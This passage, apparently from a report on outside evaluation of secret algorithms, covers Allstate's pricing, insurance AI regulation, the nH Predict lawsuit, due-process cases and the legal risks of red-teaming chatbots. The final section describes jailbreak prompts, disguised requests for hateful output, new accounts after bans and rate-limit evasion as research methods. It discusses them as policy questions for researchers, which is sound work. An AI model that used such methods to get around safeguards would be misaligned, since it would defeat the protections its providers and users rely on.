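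Allstate received the analysis and its code before publication. It declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. It said that its plans complied with state law and that the Maryland proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption." It also called the reporting misleading because the plan had never taken effect. That is a good reason not to claim that Maryland drivers lost money, but it is a weaker objection to the description of the algorithm, although Allstate says it varies its models from state to state.

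Maryland rejected Allstate's plan in May 2014 because it treated customers with the same risk differently. The public database listed the filing as "withdrawn" and omitted the rejection letter. When the reporters first asked for the letter, the state told them it didn't exist. In 2015 Allstate told Louisiana's regulators that no state had disapproved the method, and described the Maryland plan as withdrawn.

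### Why nobody could repeat the study elsewhere

Filings in at least ten other states mentioned retention models in Allstate's current car insurance prices. None of the filings the reporters reviewed contained individual customers' prices. Allstate had placed some details of its algorithm in confidential exhibits, which kept outsiders from reviewing them. A Georgia official declined to explain why his state had found the method discriminatory, saying the law required him to protect the data.

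Independent evaluation also depended on what regulators had requested, since unsealing a filing reveals only what the insurer submitted. Maryland had the table because its regulators asked for more than Allstate had first provided, and regulators elsewhere may never have asked. New Mexico approved Allstate's filing without review, as it normally did, and its officials didn't know whether the company was using a retention model there.

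The Maryland study is easy to recheck because The Markup's *investigation allstates algorithm* provides the data and code. More evidence about Allstate's pricing emerged in California after a federal court referred a lawsuit to the insurance commissioner. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reports on documents from the resulting proceeding, which the parties had just agreed to mediate.

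### What regulators can now demand

Regulators have also struggled to understand these models. Louisiana's chief actuary told The Markup, "Heck, we don't even know half the models' names." Since then the NAIC and several states have tried to get more information from insurers and their vendors.

The NAIC's December 2023 model bulletin on AI calls for insurers to have a written program for managing AI and to be able to show regulators how they test their models, including purchased ones. It also encourages contracts that give insurers audit rights and require vendors to cooperate with regulators, where such terms are appropriate and available, but vendors can refuse them. An analyst from AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators that the right to test a vendor's system can be much harder to obtain than other safeguards (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H)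 Working Group*, 2026). The NAIC can't impose the bulletin on states. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that about half had adopted it in full or in part.

The NAIC drafted a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool (since renamed), to help regulators examine insurers' models. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists the 12 states that agreed to pilot it, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania. The pilot began in March 2026. Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it separately. Regulators aimed to adopt a final version at their fall meeting.

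NAIC's September 2026 draft *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* asks insurers how many AI systems they use, what data goes into them and how they test them. For each high-risk model, insurers must identify any outside developer and explain whether they can modify the model themselves. Insurers set the criteria for "high-risk," so a regulator could miss a harmful model that an insurer had rated as safe. The draft partly addresses this by asking for an inventory of models with the insurer's rating of each. State regulators keep the answers confidential as far as their own laws allow.

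The questionnaire goes to insurers, so regulators can't use it to get information that only a vendor has. The NAIC's proposed vendor framework would let regulators ask the vendor directly. The NAIC's *12/9/25 Exposure Draft* (2025) covered every insurance function that directly affects consumers, but the July 2026 version, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home insurance. Vendors would voluntarily join a registry and commit to answering regulators' questions within set times. On request, they should provide documentation, test results (including any from bias tests) and records of changes.

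A vendor could still refuse, but a state could then forbid insurers to use its product. Under the July draft, if a vendor marks information in the registry as confidential, the NAIC will share it only with states that have the legal authority to keep it secret. States may therefore have to pass new secrecy laws to get access. A state with strong disclosure rules might get less information from the registry than one that keeps everything secret, though it could still require a filing under its own law.

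Colorado and New York have gone further on testing. Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. The main rule requires life insurers, and since October 2025 car and health insurers, to document their tests for discrimination, the results and any corrections, and to report to the state on their compliance. In 2023 Colorado also circulated a draft rule that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent in price, they would have to investigate which outside data contributed to it.

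In Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services said it expects insurers to check whether a model disadvantages a protected group, whether there is a legitimate reason for the difference and whether a less discriminatory alternative would work. Insurers should not rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product is fair, or use a vendor's secrecy to justify giving a rejected applicant vague reasons. The letter interprets existing law and is not a new statute, but the department can check insurers' compliance when it examines them.

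| Measure | Who may inspect | Can a vendor refuse? | Do results become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | State regulators, through the insurer | Yes, unless its contract requires cooperation | No |
| NAIC questionnaire | State regulators, through the insurer | Yes, unless its contract requires cooperation | Generally no |
| NAIC vendor framework (draft) | State regulators, directly | Yes, but a state may then ban its product | Depends on state records law |
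| Colorado's SB 21-169 rules | Colorado's insurance commissioner | The insurer remains responsible | The rules don't require publication |
| New York's circular letter | The Department of Financial Services | The insurer remains responsible | No, but rejected applicants should get specific reasons |

### Algorithms that help decide health claims

Rate filings reveal little about how a health insurer decides whether to pay for a particular treatment. Insurers now use algorithms to help make many of these decisions. One such algorithm, UnitedHealth's nH Predict, is the subject of a lawsuit over denied care.

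Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Any algorithm involved must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group. State regulators can inspect the algorithm to check compliance. The law also covers algorithms that an insurer uses through a contractor, so an insurer whose vendor refuses an inspection risks breaking the law.

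SB 1120 gives the public somewhat more information than the pricing rules do. Insurers' written policies must describe how they use and oversee these algorithms, and anyone can request the policies. An insurer might explain when a doctor reviews the algorithm's recommendation, but it doesn't have to disclose how often the recommendation is wrong. The law doesn't give patients or researchers a right to inspect the algorithm.

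Texas and Maryland passed similar laws in 2025 that let their insurance commissioners inspect automated systems for reviewing care. The Texas commissioner can also audit these systems, and can do either at any time. State laws of this kind generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves or to private Medicare plans, which are governed mainly by federal rules. A state inspector may therefore be able to examine an insurer's use of an algorithm for one patient, but not its use of the same algorithm for a patient with a different type of coverage.

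### The dispute over disclosure

Insurers and vendors worry most about competitors. At the August 2026 meeting, Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council, a trade group, objected that a public registry would reveal which vendors each insurer uses. McKenney and Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, replied that this information is already public and that only the proprietary parts of the models are confidential. McKenney added that vendors could use the registry to show regulators information they withhold from insurers.

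McKenney's arrangement would protect vendors from their own customers, but it fits badly with the rest of the framework, which still requires insurers to validate the models they buy. Kristen Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked regulators to recognize the practical limits of insurers' oversight and argued that insurers should not lose a valuable product because its vendor won't disclose proprietary information. Her concern is reasonable for insurers that already depend on one vendor. But if vendors could refuse without consequences, those with the most to hide would have especially little reason to register.

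In 2014 the Consumer Federation of America used Allstate's public Wisconsin filing to show that the company had divided its customers into nearly 100,000 segments, and urged regulators to reject the method. Allstate called the group's letter "flawed speculation." By early 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued statements prohibiting "price optimization," which means setting prices partly by factors other than risk. The letter was only one of several pressures on the states, but it relied on a filing that could have been kept confidential under a broader trade secret claim.

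Publishing a table like Maryland's might help a competitor find customers whom Allstate was overcharging, which would hurt Allstate but probably benefit those customers. Privacy is a better reason for caution, because a date of birth, sex and approximate location are often enough to identify someone. A regulator could publish age bands and larger areas instead of exact dates of birth and locations, and researchers could still compare most of the prices.

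Insurers also argue that customers could game a model they understood. For example, a driver might give a false address to get a lower price, but drivers already know that location matters, and insurers can check addresses. Gaming a retention model would mean shopping around or threatening to leave, which doesn't make anyone a riskier driver. Stolyarov had earlier told The Markup that drivers can't anticipate which everyday decisions will raise their premiums. If insurers want prices to encourage safer driving, they have to tell drivers what affects those prices.

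The industry's complaint about duplicate examinations has more merit. A national insurer could receive similar questions from dozens of states, each with its own confidentiality rules. One comment letter published by the NAIC asked for explicit limits on repeated requests and clearer protection for companies' answers. Under the September draft of the questionnaire, a company can point to answers it has already given another state. Regulators may accept those answers if they are still current, but they don't have to, because the NAIC cannot make one state rely on another's review.

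California, one of the pilot states, is conducting its own survey of insurers' AI, including the role of vendors, with answers due on December 30, 2026. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state has invited researchers and consumer advocates to a workshop on December 15 about transparency and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology.

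## Lawsuits: how courts open secret models and keep the results sealed

State inspectors generally can't check how private Medicare plans use algorithms, so some patients who lost coverage under these plans have sued. Unlike a hospital analyst or university researcher, a private person who files a civil lawsuit in an American court can force a company to hand over documents it wants to keep secret, and a judge can punish the company if it refuses.

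### How a litigant reaches a secret model

The person suing (the plaintiff) first has to survive a motion to dismiss, in which the company usually argues that the claim would fail even if every factual allegation were true. At this stage, the plaintiff has to describe plausibly how a model caused harm before seeing any of the company's records, so complaints often rely on journalism, leaks and published statistics.

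The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. In federal court, a party can get any information relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged.

A company may object that the material is a trade secret, but in federal civil cases this objection is weaker than the attorney-client privilege that protected Workday's bias tests. Under *In re Remington Arms*, a 1991 decision of the appeals court that covers Minnesota, the company must show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosing it might cause harm. The plaintiff must then show that the information is relevant and necessary to the case. The judge weighs that need against the harm, and can reduce the harm with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

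The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) in a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna has a "confidential" tier and an "attorneys' eyes only" tier for information that could seriously help a competitor. The model order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California adds an optional tier for source code. Under that tier, an expert reads the code on a secured computer with no internet access, can print only limited extracts, and must promise in writing to obey the order. After the case ends, recipients must return or destroy what they received.

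A protective order covers what the parties give each other. If they file the material with the court, a party that wants it kept from the public must ask the judge to seal it. Judges are supposed to be stricter about sealing than about granting protective orders, because the public has a right to see what courts base their decisions on.

| Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | The public can read the allegations, but can't tell whether they are true |
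| Requests and objections | The plaintiff's lawyers learn what kinds of records exist; the public learns some of this if the judge has to settle a dispute |
| Production under a protective order | The lawyers and approved experts see secret material; the plaintiff may not see the most sensitive part |
| Expert review | Both sides' lawyers read the experts' findings |
| Filing and sealing | The judge sees everything filed; the public sees whatever is not sealed |
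| Trial or settlement | A trial makes much of the evidence public; a settlement may reveal nothing |

### The claims about nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They are seeking a class action on behalf of everyone who lost benefits in the same way.

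The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that this estimate in effect determines when coverage ends, and that naviHealth disciplines or fires employees who depart from it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected length.

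UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. The company maintains that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

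But UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care. The estimate could therefore affect when patients lose coverage even if, as the company says, physicians make every denial. To test this, an evaluator would need to compare the predicted discharge dates with the review dates and the dates coverage ended.

### Where the 90 percent error rate comes from

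The 90 percent error rate that headlines and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is an allegation in the complaint, and no court has found it to be true. Potter explains that the plaintiffs based it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

If UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials, at those rates patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have rechecked the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all were mistaken. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 90 percent. But many elderly patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, so the rate could still be high.

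A reversal also doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. The person deciding the appeal may have seen new medical records, or the original denial may have had nothing to do with the estimate. Reversals are common in private Medicare plans generally. Potter cites 2023 figures showing that patients appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval, and that more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

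The plaintiffs have somewhat better evidence that UnitedHealth's decisions changed. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. However, naviHealth began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, when the company says it also began using nH Predict for them. The denial rate alone therefore can't show whether the increase came from the tool, the new reviewers or their instructions.

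### What the judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the two based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and he reasoned that a court could check whether the company had kept that promise without deciding how much care anyone deserved. The remaining dispute was about who made the decisions, which made it harder to demand evidence about whether the tool was accurate.

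UnitedHealth then asked to split discovery into two stages and deal first with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, September 8, 2025). By February 2026 the company had produced more than 5,500 documents, but the parties still disagreed about 14 requests.

One of these requests sought records of UnitedHealth's "Responsible AI Board." According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the company first replied that no such board existed and later acknowledged an "Artificial Intelligence Review Board." Outsiders can easily run into this problem because they have to name records they have never seen.

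Elkins decided the requests in the court's *Order* (2026) of March 9.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | It may withhold | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals, design and use; names of its developers | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | Not shown to be relevant to the contract claims |
| Care reviews | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals | A sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use the tool there, which the plaintiffs could not rebut |
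| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into AI or nH Predict in reviews of care after a hospital stay | Records of internal investigations | Request too broad |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | – | – |
| Employees | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees | Not shown to be relevant enough |
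| Decision-makers | Names of those involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | Names for all other patients in the proposed class | Thousands of employees were involved |
| Money | Papers on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and projected savings | Overall revenue, profits and company value | Not relevant to contract damages |

Elkins based these limits on relevance and burden and did not discuss trade secrets. UnitedHealth could therefore withhold its source code without proving that the code was a trade secret or that disclosure would harm the company. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's commentary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, treats the ruling as a sign that courts may order companies to reveal the inner workings of such tools. The plaintiffs should get the design documents, so this is partly right, but an expert can't run or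 rebuild nH Predict from those documents.

The plaintiffs may not need the code to prove their claim. UnitedHealth has agreed to provide claims data and a sample of patient files for the proposed class. If the files contain the tool's estimates, experts can check whether coverage tended to end on the predicted day even when patients' conditions differed. The missing data would matter more for a broader question, such as whether nH Predict underestimates the needs of patients who live alone.

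### Sealed papers and the state of the case

The parties' *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026) concerned one physician's review form about the care of one of the patients. Both sides wanted it sealed because it contained the patient's health information, and Elkins agreed in July 2026. This is a good reason for secrecy, unrelated to protecting the model. The court's *Order* (2024) shows that another magistrate judge kept 39 documents under seal in August 2024, also at both sides' request.

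The court does limit sealing. Under its *Amended Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), a party can't justify sealing a document just by showing that someone marked it confidential under the protective order. Agreement between the parties isn't always enough either. The same court denied a joint motion to seal documents in an unrelated case, *Marden's Ark, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2021), and UnitedHealth asked it to reconsider.

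Most of what UnitedHealth has produced about nH Predict is probably out of public view simply because neither side has had to file it with the court. More of it may become public, at least in redacted form, when the plaintiffs ask the judge to certify the class.

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply with the March order but later extended the deadline for some records to May 20, according to the court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). On September 1 she let the company add a defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which can block claims that customers overpaid when a regulator has approved the price. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers had objected that they had claimed overpayment since 2023 and that the defense came too late for them to gather evidence about it.

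The same ruling, recorded in the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. The May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set December 31, 2026, as the deadline for requesting class certification and December 2027 as the earliest trial date. Those dates may have moved, since Elkins asked for new proposals and Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order from September 18. After three years, no court has decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment. William Hull, one of the patients who sued, has died, and the plaintiffs have asked the court to let his executors take his place (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).

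### Secret formulas and due process

The *Lokken* plaintiffs have to rely on a contract because UnitedHealth is a private company. When a government uses a secret model, the people affected can also invoke the Constitution, which forbids governments from taking away liberty or property without due process. Due process usually requires the government to give its reasons and a fair chance to contest them.

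Houston's school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test scores, and it used these ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial but did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public agency's use of secret algorithms for important employment decisions violates due process, the court should strike down the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

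*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned Idaho's Medicaid program, which used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. Soon after the lawsuit began, the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. The plaintiffs' experts could then examine how officials had built it, and they found that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records in the process. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

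In *State v. Loomis*, decided the same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the person seeking information. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report that included risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighted the answers to its questions.

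The Wisconsin court held that Loomis had received due process because he could check the answers and criminal records that went into his scores, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required future reports to warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

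The outcomes differ partly because of how much depended on the secret calculation. Idaho's formula set the budget, and a low score could lead to a Houston teacher's dismissal, but the Wisconsin court considered COMPAS only one factor among several. The remedies also affected different interests. Idaho had built its own formula, so disclosing it did not harm a vendor's business, and the Houston judge could protect teachers without making SAS disclose its secrets. Loomis wanted a new sentence, and granting one might have encouraged many other prisoners to challenge theirs.

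The reasoning in *Loomis* about checking the inputs is weak. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record, was denied parole after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his form but could not show how much it had raised his score, because he didn't know the weights.

### Wexler's argument and the reply

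In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege at all. Such a privilege lets a developer withhold relevant evidence unless the defendant can show a need for it, which is hard to do without having seen it. Wexler would have judges require disclosure under a protective order, as they commonly do when companies sue each other. Trade secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a company's work, and a criminal defendant is unlikely to become a competitor of the developer.

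Developers reply that an expert who reads the code might leak it or later work for a competitor, and that a small company might stop making forensic tools if every trial put its main asset at risk. They also argue that testing a program on samples with known answers shows its accuracy better than reading its code does. In 2015 a California appeals court sided with the developer of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes mixed DNA samples, because the defendant had not shown that he needed the source code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the program's code under a protective order.

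The developers are right that testing is usually the best way to measure an error rate, but code can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to let a defense expert see the code of its own DNA program. The expert found an undisclosed function that dropped some data from the calculation. The city maintained that this made little difference to the results. A protective order initially kept the code secret from everyone outside the case, including other defendants. The judge lifted the order in 2017 at the request of the news organization ProPublica, which published the code. The case is good evidence for Wexler's view that courts can manage disclosure, although a government laboratory has less to fear from competitors than a small company does.

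### The European approach

In the European Union, a person can seek an explanation without first suing for damages. The GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved." In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated the customer's credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which had supplied the rating, cited trade secrecy when the customer asked how it had reached the result.

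The EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer is entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the rating. Sending a complex formula that the customer can't understand isn't enough. Explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result may be. For example, a rejected customer might learn that the rating would have been high enough without two unpaid bills. Such an explanation would have helped Rodríguez, who needed to know how much one wrong answer had affected his score.

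If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets in advance.

Under this procedure, the company no longer decides what stays secret, but customers are entitled only to an explanation of their own case, not to error rates or other customers' records. The procedure also covers only decisions made solely by automated means, though the court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A European insurer could therefore say, as UnitedHealth did, that physicians make the decisions, and the dispute would again depend on how closely they follow the tool.

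### Lawsuits as a form of evaluation

Discovery can produce evidence that an outside evaluator would rarely get by asking. UnitedHealth has to disclose how it disciplined staff and how much it expected to save, neither of which would appear in the tool's inputs and outputs. Witnesses also testify under oath, so they risk prosecution if they lie.

The judge, though, has to decide a legal claim, which may not require measuring the model's accuracy. The *Lokken* plaintiffs' case against UnitedHealth could depend on whether they prove that nH Predict displaced physicians, regardless of how accurate its estimates were.

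The process also moves more slowly than the software changes. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023, six months before the lawsuit began. The case against Cigna, also filed in 2023, concerns a system that allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches. Under an April *Minute Order* (2026), the parties will still be filing arguments about class certification in February 2027.

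Evidence from one case may not help in the next, because protective orders commonly restrict confidential material to the case in which a company produced it. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict. Lawyers suing Humana may have to make the same requests and face the same objections, and could get a different answer about the source code.

Most civil cases end without a trial, often in a settlement with confidential terms. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the *Lokken* plaintiffs proposed holding settlement talks before mid-November 2026, and UnitedHealth proposed January 2027. A settlement on behalf of a certified class would need the judge's approval, so its main terms would be public, but the company's internal documents and the experts' analysis of them could remain secret.

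The Houston teachers settled publicly in 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify. SAS kept its method secret and did not have to show how accurate the scores had been.

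## Testing without permission and the case for a safe harbor

Anyone can test a public chatbot, whereas the Houston teachers could not run SAS's software to check their scores. A researcher who opens an account and tests a chatbot has signed no NDA, owes no client confidentiality and keeps her own records of what the system did. But she has accepted the provider's terms of service, and the provider can close the account she depends on.

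Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot will write abuse about a religious minority when a user disguises the request. She sends 2,000 disguised requests and counts the abusive answers. The provider's usage policy forbids users to generate hate speech, so every answer that reveals a fault also puts her in breach of the policy.

### Terms of service and account bans

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of at least six prohibited common methods of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. The prohibited methods included "jailbreaks," which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

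A provider can sue a user for breaking its terms, but it would struggle to show that a few thousand paid queries caused it any loss. Closing the user's account is easier and doesn't require going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check these cases. The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

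A banned researcher may also lose access she needs for unrelated projects. Some researchers therefore choose milder tests, such as probing text instead of more disturbing images, or share their findings only with close contacts. The paper bases this evidence on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, and acknowledges that it leaves out people whom the terms deterred completely. It also reports that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, so the policy doesn't always stop a test it prohibits.

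### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law from 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. A company that has lost at least $5,000 can also sue under the law. For years, companies and prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had no authorization to use the site.

The argument threatened researchers who test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms treated people differently by race or sex. The sites prohibited false information, so the academics asked a court to rule that their research would not be a crime. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA.

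The Supreme Court narrowed the law for the whole country a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. The Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

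While a researcher's account is active, she has access to the system, and she enters a disguised request in the same text box as any other. Her legal position is weaker after a ban. In 2016, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop and blocked its IP address. A researcher who opens a new account after a similar letter could face the same claim.

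The Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and a test for hate speech or bias might not count as security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

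No AI company is known to have sued an academic under the CFAA for jailbreaking a chatbot. But in 2024 OpenAI alleged that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT to get it to reproduce the newspaper's articles. OpenAI made the allegation while defending itself against the newspaper's copyright lawsuit, not in a CFAA claim. Still, a researcher could reasonably worry that a company would call her own prompts hacking.

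### The copyright rulemaking

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. Security researchers already have one, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for another that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Academics, the Justice Department and members of Congress supported protection for AI research. The proposal came to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems.

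The Office denied it in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Under the standard in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, supporters must show that section 1201 is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The Office concluded that it does not prohibit the most common methods of testing AI in the first place. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose staff took part in the proceeding, the Office named three:

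- using jailbreak prompts to get around a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how many requests a user may send in a given time

The ruling gives the researcher a good answer if a provider threatens her under section 1201. But she doesn't have an exemption, and opening a new account may still breach the provider's terms or give it a CFAA claim even if it doesn't violate section 1201. Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption to study bias or accuracy, because the existing exemption is limited to security research.

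The next round of exemptions has begun, and on October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office said it intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or broader exemptions, along with the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The new exemptions will not take effect until October 2027, whether or not one of the classes would cover AI research.

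### Two disputes over social media research

Social media companies have used both account bans and lawsuits against researchers. In 2020 New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and its explanations of why they saw each one. Facebook demanded that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which cut off their access to its ad archive and other research tools. Facebook cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook did not sue, and volunteers could keep using the extension.

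X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023. The nonprofit had used an automated tool to collect posts ("scraping"), which X's terms prohibited, and had allegedly used another organization's login to a service that licensed X's data. X claimed that CCDH's reports about hate speech had driven away advertisers and cost it at least tens of millions of dollars. Judge Breyer dismissed the case in 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (*X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*).

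The reasons for the dismissal protect other researchers less than that sentence suggests. Under California law, a company can recover such losses for breach of contract only if they were foreseeable when the parties made the contract. CCDH had joined Twitter in 2019, before Elon Musk bought the company and restored the banned accounts that CCDH later studied. Gurakar explains for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported CCDH in court, that the CFAA claim failed because X had not shown a loss of the kind the Act covers, such as technological harm to computers or data. Breyer did not decide whether a company can enforce a ban on scraping.

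X has since changed its terms so that anyone who views more than a million posts in a day owes it $15,000 per million, which avoids the need to prove a loss. It also appealed the dismissal. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed skeptical of X's arguments at the hearing, but the appeal appears to be undecided. CCDH has won so far, but the litigation has lasted more than three years, and a graduate student could hardly afford to defend a case for that long.

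### The safe harbor proposal

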